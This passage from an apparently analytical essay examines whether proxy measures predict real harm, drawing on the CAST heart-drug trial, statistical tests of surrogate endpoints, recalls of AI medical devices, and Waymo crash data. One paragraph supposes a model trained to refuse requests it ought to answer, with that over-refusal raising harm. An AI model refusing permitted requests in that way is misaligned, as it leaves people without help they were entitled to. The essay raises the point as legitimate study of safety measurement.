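| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

This is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped giving patients either drug. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the researchers stopped that part early too, because of excess deaths soon after treatment began.

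In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye note that drug companies' earlier records on more than 3,000 patients showed no sign of the lethal effect. Some heart patients die whatever treatment they get, so extra deaths are hard to notice without a comparison group.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

Suppose 10% of patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 2% of patients without them, and a drug removes the extra beats from everyone who takes it. If the beats cause the additional deaths, mortality among treated patients will fall from 10% to 2%. If scar tissue in the heart causes both the beats and the deaths, mortality will stay at 10%. If scar tissue is the cause and the drug also kills 5% of patients in some other way, mortality will rise to about 15%.

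Among untreated patients, the extra beats carry the same amount of information about death in all three cases. An analyst with perfect records of a million untreated patients could measure how well the beats predict death, but could not tell from those records what the drug would do.

Ensor and Weir (2019), in *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory*, call the worst outcome the *surrogate paradox*. In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with better surrogate values do better, but the treatment makes patients worse. This can happen because treatments often work through several pathways, some of which bypass the surrogate.

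Safety scores could fail in the same way. Models that refuse more dangerous requests might cause fewer injuries because careful developers both train their models to refuse and monitor their products closely. If a careless developer trains its model to refuse the same requests, the model's score will rise, but the developer's monitoring will still be poor. If the training also makes the model refuse requests it should answer, injuries could increase.

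### How medicine tests a surrogate

In 1989, the year of the first CAST results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain in a review of the field. A surrogate is valid for a treatment if testing whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid way of testing whether it affects the true outcome. For this to work, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and a treatment that changes the surrogate has to change the average risk of the outcome. The most demanding condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, this means

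I(Z;T|S) = 0.

Knowing which treatment a patient had would then add no information about the patient's outcome beyond what the surrogate value provides. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Using Information-Theoretic Measure of Association* (Pardo, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) writes this as a chain, Z → S → T, from treatment through surrogate to outcome. The data-processing inequality requires the same kind of chain, from a test score through a model's behaviour to harm.

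CAST shows that extra heartbeats fail Prentice's standard for a surrogate endpoint. If the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing extra beats, and fewer extra beats had meant a lower risk of death, the drug group would have had fewer deaths.

Showing that a surrogate passes is much harder than showing that it fails. A trial that finds no remaining effect of treatment may have been too small to detect one, just as a benchmark with no failures can't show that a model never fails. A surrogate that passes for one drug may also fail for another with different side effects. In AI, the equivalent of a treatment is a change to the model, such as a new training method, so a score that correctly predicted the effect of one change could fail to predict the effect of the next.

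#### Association between patients and between trials

Later statisticians measured a surrogate's strength at two levels instead of rating it pass or fail. *Patient-level association* is the degree to which patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, after adjusting for treatment. *Trial-level association* is the degree to which treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Measuring trial-level association requires many trials, because each trial contributes only one pair of effects, one on the surrogate and one on the outcome.

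A doctor can use a surrogate with only patient-level association to identify patients in danger, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a new drug based on its surrogate results needs trial-level association. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026), a study of surrogates in blood cancer, notes that patient-level estimates are often quite large when trial-level estimates barely reach or fall short of the thresholds for a valid surrogate.

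Regulators still use surrogates without strong evidence of this kind. Pardo and colleagues cite a review in which only 11 of 89 studies found a correlation of at least 0.85 between a surrogate and the outcome it replaced. Yet 55 of the 83 cancer-drug approvals in the United States between 2009 and 2014 used at least one surrogate. US regulators approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer based on a surrogate result and later withdrew the approval because further evidence did not confirm that patients lived longer.

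For AI models, a patient corresponds to a response or a conversation, and a trial corresponds to a comparison between two models or two versions of one model. Danger ratings that help filter responses but don't help choose between models have only a response-level association with harm. An A/B test that measured both the rating and the harm would supply one data point for trial-level association, however many users took part. The three GPT-5 releases that Williams and colleagues studied come close to being three such data points, although the outcome was graded misbehaviour, not harm.

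### Measuring surrogacy with mutual information

Patient-level association used to be hard to compare between studies, because statisticians had different measures for survival times, test results and yes-or-no outcomes. Alonso Abad and Molenberghs (2006), in *Surrogate Marker Evaluation from an Information Theory Perspective*, proposed a single measure based on mutual information I:

R² = 1 − exp(−2I).

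Here I is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The formula converts mutual information, which has no upper limit for continuous quantities, to a scale from zero to one. R² is zero if the surrogate and the outcome are independent. Half a bit of mutual information gives an R² of 0.5, and one bit gives 0.75. If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution, R² is the square of their correlation. The same formula works for trials if I is the information that a treatment's effect on the surrogate provides about its effect on the outcome.

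For a yes-or-no outcome, mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the outcome, H(T), so even a perfect surrogate has an R² of only 1 − exp(−2H(T)). This maximum is 0.75 for an outcome that happens half the time and 0.11 for one that happens 1% of the time. Statisticians therefore divide R² by the maximum, so that a perfect surrogate scores one.

Ensor and Weir calculated patient-level and trial-level R² for CLOTS 3, a trial of 2,876 stroke patients at 94 centres that tested inflatable sleeves for preventing blood clots in the legs. They asked whether a clot or death within 30 days could stand in for a seven-point scale of disability and death at six months. The patient-level R² was 0.173 (95% interval 0.141 to 0.188), and the trial-level R², calculated with centres in place of trials, was 0.186 (0.048 to 0.374). By a common rule of thumb, a surrogate is valid if both figures exceed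 0.80 and poor if either is below 0.50, so this one is poor. But the sleeves did reduce clots and improve survival, so a treatment's effect on a poor surrogate can still have the same direction as its effect on survival in a single trial.

Their simulations showed two problems that could arise when applying the method to AI models. When they reduced a perfect continuous surrogate to a yes-or-no result, its patient-level R² fell to about 0.48. A safety test that reports only pass or fail may lose information in the same way. They also found that small numbers of trials make weak surrogates look strong. When the true trial-level R² was 0.30, the median estimate was between 0.24 and 0.30 with 30 trials, but between 0.64 and 0.68 with five. A study of five model updates could easily overestimate a surrogate's strength in the same way.

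*An information-theoretic approach for the evaluation of surrogate endpoints* (Alonso, Van der Elst and colleagues, 2016) develops a causal version of the approach for yes-or-no surrogates and outcomes. It measures how much a treatment's effect on a patient's surrogate reveals about its effect on the same patient's outcome. Nobody can observe these effects directly, because each patient gets either the drug or the placebo, so the researchers calculate the measure for the range of possibilities that fit the data. AI testers have a partial advantage because they can send the same prompt to two models and compare the answers, but they can't observe how the same user would have fared with each.

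### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are one of the few areas where public records cover AI products both with and without reported problems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, most of which help doctors read scans. Nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. This route doesn't require prospective testing on people.

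*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them. Of these events, 43.4% happened within a year of the device's clearance. The paper also classified the clinical evidence that each maker had reported to the FDA.

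| Reported clinical validation | Recalls per recalled device |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 |
| Retrospective, using existing data | 1.9 |
| Prospective trial | 2.0 |

These averages leave out the 890 devices without a recall, so they don't measure how likely each kind of device was to be recalled. The average of 3.4 has a standard deviation of 5.1, which means that a few devices had many recalls. The odds of any recall are a better comparison. They were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation as for devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

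#### The information at device level

Lee and colleagues don't give the number of unrecalled devices in each group, so their data can't be used to calculate mutual information. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives these counts for 903 devices authorised up to August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
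|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| All | 903 | 43 | 4.8% |

Knowing a device's study status reduces the uncertainty about whether it had a recall by about 3.5%, from 0.276 bits of entropy to 0.266. The mutual information is about 0.010 bits, and the adjusted R² is 0.04. If recalls were unrelated to study status and devices were independent of one another, a table this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

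The link is therefore probably real, but it is weak compared with Finley's forecasts, which removed about 25% of the uncertainty about tornadoes. A hospital that avoided every device without a reported study would have avoided 30 of the 43 recalled devices, but also 368 of the 860 devices that were not recalled.

Other facts about a device provide more information about recalls than its study status does. Makers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were only software. This distinction provides 0.027 bits, nearly three times as much as study status. The recall record of earlier products is also informative. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) found that 11.4% of 35,176 devices of all kinds cleared through 510(k) had a recall. Devices whose makers had cited at least three existing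 products with ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices without such citations.

#### The time-to-recall analysis

Devices that have been on the market longer have had more time to be recalled, so Ren and colleagues estimated the *hazard*, which is the rate of recalls among devices that haven't yet had one. The hazard for devices with missing study information was 1.39 times that for devices with a reported study. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.84 and 3.52 (the 95% credible interval).

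The data are therefore compatible with no difference, or even a slightly lower hazard. Ren and colleagues still describe the hazard as higher because they counted any factor as a risk if the probability that it raised the hazard was at least 80%, a much weaker standard than the usual 95%. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimate the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information is missing. The intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely.

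In the raw counts, devices with missing information were recalled 2.8 times as often as those with a study. The drop to 1.39 probably comes partly from adjusting for other differences, such as hardware. It may also come partly from the statistical method, which pulls weak effects towards zero to avoid false discoveries.

The analysis also adjusts for problems that people reported after the device went on sale, which could hide a real effect. If makers who skip clinical studies sell devices that confuse users, and the confusion leads to recalls, then comparing only devices with the same record of user problems would remove much of the effect of skipping the study. Some of these records are manufacturers' notices of corrective action, so they may describe the same event as the recall.

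Ren's and Lee's teams started from nearly the same FDA list, so Ren's results do not independently confirm Lee's. Neither paper shows that requiring clinical studies would prevent recalls. Careful companies may both run more studies and build better products, in which case forcing a careless company to run a study might change little.

### What recalls and reported studies leave out

A device can be recalled before it hurts anyone. Of the 182 events that Lee and colleagues found, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, but the study doesn't report how many patients were misdiagnosed or harmed. Manufacturers also start most recalls themselves, so a company that ignores complaints can have fewer recalls than one that quickly recalls faulty devices to prevent injuries. Companies can also fix faults through software updates that they don't label as recalls.

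Another limitation of the proxy is that it records whether a maker reported a study, not how well the device did in it. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the data that Ren's team used, reports that 183 of the 505 devices with a study had a published sensitivity, the share of real cases that the device detects. Only three of the recalled devices had one, which is too few to estimate whether devices with better scores have fewer recalls.

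Better study designs were not associated with fewer recalls either. Among devices whose makers stated the design, 4 of the 53 with prospective or randomised studies were recalled, compared with 1 of the 193 with retrospective studies. Five recalls are too few to support a conclusion. Riskier devices may also be more likely to get a demanding study, in which case such studies could be associated with more recalls even if they help to prevent them.

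In the preprint *PROACTIVE-AI*, Oliveira Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026) claim much more accurate predictions. They trained a program on 1,302 devices, using Lee's data for the recalled ones. In the test set, the program rated a recalled device as riskier than an unrecalled one about 96% of the time. But the two groups' records came in different formats, with 82 columns for recalled devices and 21 for the others. The researchers filled the gaps with placeholders and a language model, mostly in the records of recalled devices. The program may therefore have learned to recognise how a record was put together, which would not help predict whether a new device will be recalled.

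Company type also makes the recall data hard to interpret. In Lee's data, publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recalls, or about ten times as many recalls per device as other companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Larger companies may also have more staff to investigate complaints, and so find more faults in equally good products. Among recalled devices, those from public companies were more likely to lack validation, so the effect of missing validation may be hard to separate from the effect of how companies find faults. Lee's analysis adjusts for whether a company is public, but not for how thoroughly it looks for problems.

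It also doesn't adjust for exposure, the number of scans each device has read. Suppose two devices share a fault that appears once in 100,000 scans. A device that has read a million scans will almost certainly have revealed the fault, while one that has read 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of having revealed it. If the heavily used device has no reported study, the missing study will look like a cause of recalls, and if the lightly used device has none, its low use will hide a real risk. Time on the market is a poor substitute for the number of scans, because one hospital may use a device once a week and another on every patient.

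## Self-driving cars: disengagements, hard braking and crashes

A self-driving car's exposure is easy to count in miles, whereas public records don't show how many scans an AI medical device has read. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report their automated vehicles' crashes. Police also grade crashes by severity, so analysts can calculate a rate for each grade and compare it with the rate for human drivers. Self-driving cars are therefore much better suited than chatbots to testing whether a proxy predicts harm.

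NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, which leaves a gap in the record. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues work at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* they say it is the only company they know of that has released both its crash data and detailed mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files reports, but without mileage it can compare only the mix of crash types, not how often the cars crash. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found a slight rise in the number of incidents and a slight fall in incidents per million miles, neither of them statistically significant. The rate is also hard to interpret because the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California.

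### How many miles a safety claim needs

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives

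n = −ln 0.05 / λ ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

The rule of three applies to miles as it does to prompts. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than the human rate. To estimate its own rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

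Comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers takes far fewer miles for less severe crashes. In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) did the same kind of calculation with records from human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. They estimated that such a driver causes a crash with a meaningful risk of injury about once in 170,000 miles. If a driverless fleet drove 510,000 miles without causing such a crash, that would show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human drivers' rate.

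### California's disengagement rate

In the 2010s, companies had driven too few miles for anyone to compare them by deaths, so journalists and investors often ranked them by *disengagements*, which are more frequent. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual control during testing, either because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. California requires companies that test there to report their disengagements every year. These are three companies' figures for 2019.

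| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise (owned by General Motors) | 831,000 | 68 | 12,221 |
| Lyft | 43,000 | 1,667 | 26 |

The gap between Waymo and Cruise could easily be due to chance. If their true disengagement rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 60% of the time. The gap between Waymo and Lyft, a factor of about 500, is certainly not due to chance, but it doesn't mean that Lyft's cars were 500 times as dangerous. A company at an early stage may tell its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, which raises its disengagement rate and makes its tests safer.

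The choice of test routes also affects the disengagement rate. Suppose a driver has to take over once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 50,000 miles on quiet roads. If the company does half its testing downtown, it will report about 2,000 miles per disengagement. If it does only a tenth of its testing there, it will report about 8,500, although the car is no better. The company also decides whether a takeover was necessary for safety and so has to be reported. Since the figures are public, it has an incentive to choose easy roads and to define necessary takeovers narrowly.

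Jäger and colleagues examined Waymo's disengagements and crashes. In a group of cars with test drivers, disengagements caused by software faults became less frequent after about six months. Those caused by faulty perception, such as a sensor missing an object, did not, so an overall rate can hide different trends. Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco had 14 disengagements in 1.24 million miles up to February 2024, and 21 crashes. In most of the crashes, another vehicle hit a Waymo that had stopped in traffic, and a disengagement rate provides little information about that risk. Jäger and colleagues judged Waymo at fault in five of the 21. They didn't test whether cars or periods with more disengagements had more crashes, and five crashes would be too few for such a test.

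Waymo and Cruise had nearly the same disengagement rate in 2019 but fared very differently afterwards. In October 2023, Cruise stopped driverless operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. This comparison covers only two companies, and their software changed a lot between 2019 and 2023.

### Hard braking as a sign of dangerous roads

Hard braking is a more promising proxy because cars can record it the same way on every road. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) tested whether road segments with more hard braking also have more crashes. Most of the team work at Google, and their braking data came from cars using Android Auto, Google's system for connecting a phone to a car. They compared these data with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia.

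Their model has the form

expected crashes = traffic × length × years × exp(a + b × log braking rate + controls).

Nobody appears to have fitted this kind of equation to AI models' safety scores, with models in place of road segments. The researchers used a negative binomial distribution, which allows crash counts to vary more than they would by chance alone. They controlled for road type, number of lanes, changes in the number of lanes, ramps and how much the road turns. The paper's abstract also lists speed and slope, but the published coefficients don't include them.

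The average rates imply between about 300 and 4,300 hard-braking events per recorded crash, depending on the state and type of road. The paper's own figure of 18 is instead the ratio of road segments with any hard braking to segments with any crash.

The association was positive and statistically significant in both states, but much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient b was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, a segment with ten times the braking rate would have about 70% more crashes per mile in Virginia and 5% more in California. Li and colleagues highlight a junction of two Californian freeways with more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average braking rate for the state's freeways. In their California model, that much extra braking is associated with about 9% more crashes, while a ramp multiplies the crash rate by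 about 3.5. Braking adds little information about crashes in California once an analyst knows where the ramps are.

The study compares recent braking data with crashes from the previous decade. It shows that roads with many past crashes have more hard braking now, but it doesn't test whether hard braking predicts later crashes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the result to causes that stay fairly stable, such as the layout of a road.

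#### From roads to automated drivers

A badly designed junction makes everyone brake hard, so an engineer can use braking rates to help decide which junction to rebuild. But a relation between hard braking and crashes across road segments doesn't mean that the driver who brakes hardest at a given junction is the most dangerous.

The relation between hard braking and crashes may be different again for an automated driver. People often brake hard because they noticed a danger late. A self-driving car might brake hard because it mistook a plastic bag for an obstacle, or fail to brake because it didn't detect a pedestrian. If car A brakes hard for every bag and car B misses one pedestrian in a thousand, B will brake hard less often but injure more people. A developer could also train a car to brake more gently without making it any better at noticing danger, much as the drugs in the CAST trial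 suppressed extra heartbeats without saving lives.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

Near misses are closer to crashes than hard braking is, and some researchers use extreme-value theory to extrapolate from one to the other. A common measure is *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if both continued as they were. At zero, they crash. The analyst divides the observations into blocks of time, takes the closest call in each block, and fits a distribution to these values. With the sign reversed, so that higher values are more dangerous, the chance of a crash in one block is

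1 − exp{−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

where μ is the location of the distribution, σ its spread, and ξ the same tail index that appeared in the forecasts of language-model outputs.

Suppose the blocks at one junction are an hour long, μ is −2 seconds and σ is 0.2 seconds. If ξ is zero, [1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ) becomes exp(μ/σ), and the model predicts one crash in about 22,000 hours, or 2.5 years. It predicts one every four or five months if ξ is 0.05, and one every 120 years if ξ is −0.05. An error of 0.05 is small for an estimate of ξ, so these forecasts need checking against real crashes.

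For human traffic, researchers can compare the predicted number of crashes at a set of places with the number that police recorded there. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two such lines of work, from 2014 and 2019, in which extreme-value models predicted crash frequency better than conventional statistical models. It also cites a later call for further evaluation, particularly for automated vehicles.

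Anis and colleagues fitted models to near misses that Waymo cars recorded in three cities, using 20-second blocks. Their best models improved a standard measure of fit by 6% to 11%, but a better fit to near misses does not show that the models predict crashes better. The public recordings also lack exact places and dates, which makes them hard to match with crash reports.

The method assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. That is plausible for two cars that keep braking late at the same junction. It is less plausible for a software fault that makes a car ignore one kind of object, since the car might have no near misses with such objects before it hits one.

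### Waymo's crash record

Waymo made a different kind of forecast by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the human drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo has since recorded 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to June 2026.

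| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but not for error in the human rate, which may matter more.

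These reductions agree with the direction of the Chandler forecast but can't confirm its size, because the simulation covered fatal crashes in one city and the table covers mostly milder crashes in five areas. Replaying human crashes also can't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause. A test of whether a car avoids a collision wouldn't measure what the car does afterwards, which is when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian.

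#### The independent comparison

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded research body the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's reports include minor bumps that human drivers would not report to the police, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They judged that only 22% of the automated vehicles' crashes would have been reported, even with doubtful cases included.

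| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Waymo hit another car from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Another car hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
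| Fatal | 0 | 0 (no interval given) |

The overall result is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage, but they used a different method from Waymo's and reached a similar conclusion. The results for pedestrians and cyclists are compatible with either a large reduction or an increase. Waymo's later data cover many more of these crashes and show reductions in injury crashes of 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists.

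The absence of deaths in the IIHS data is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. At the human rate, 50 million miles would involve about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 33% chance of none. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

Waymo's 271 million miles almost equal RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. *Data*, a Tucson news report, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after a passing car hit him. RAND's calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, and one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

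### Which human drivers to compare with

For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used a wider region that includes Oakland. The two teams also counted Waymo's own injury crashes differently and covered different years. Waymo had fewer injury crashes than either benchmark, but the estimated reduction is 90% with Waymo's method and 76% with the IIHS method.

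Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or vehicles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would overstate its risk relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

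Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car is older and lacks modern safety equipment. Insurance data suggest that this explains little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models.

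Human averages also include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating them doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Injury counts favour robotaxis too, because the cars often drive empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo, fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

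### Changes in software and service area

Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software. Suppose a new version caused injury crashes at three times the usual rate for its first 10 million miles. It would have about 20 such crashes instead of seven, but Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would only fall from 82% to 81%. An analyst could detect the problem by looking at that version separately. A tripled rate of serious-injury crashes would produce only about 0.3 of them in 10 million miles, too few to detect.

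A rough comparison of Waymo's successive updates shows no sign that its record got worse. Up to December 2025, it had reported 170.7 million miles and about 122 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles. Over the next 100 million miles it reported about 61 more, or 0.6 per million. The count of serious crashes stayed at about three, although about 20 more would be expected at the human rate. That count may still rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

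Waymo evaluates each new version before release, so an analyst could test whether versions with better results later have fewer crashes. That would require evaluation results, miles and crashes for each version, but the public totals combine versions. Those totals show that the versions Waymo approved had, on average, far fewer crashes than human drivers, but not whether its tests distinguish safer versions from riskier ones. Range restriction would also make any such relation harder to detect, because all the versions on the road passed.

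Where the cars drive has also changed. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of San Francisco in which an automated fleet's early test areas had a lower human crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, the fleet moved into busier areas, and the human crash rate where it drove rose to more than 30% above the county average. A forecast based on the early test areas would have been too optimistic unless the analyst adjusted for the move.

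Freeways are a larger change, and Waymo's comparison leaves them out because the company has driven few miles on them. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites. NHTSA's data showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so crash counts there would not have revealed the problem.
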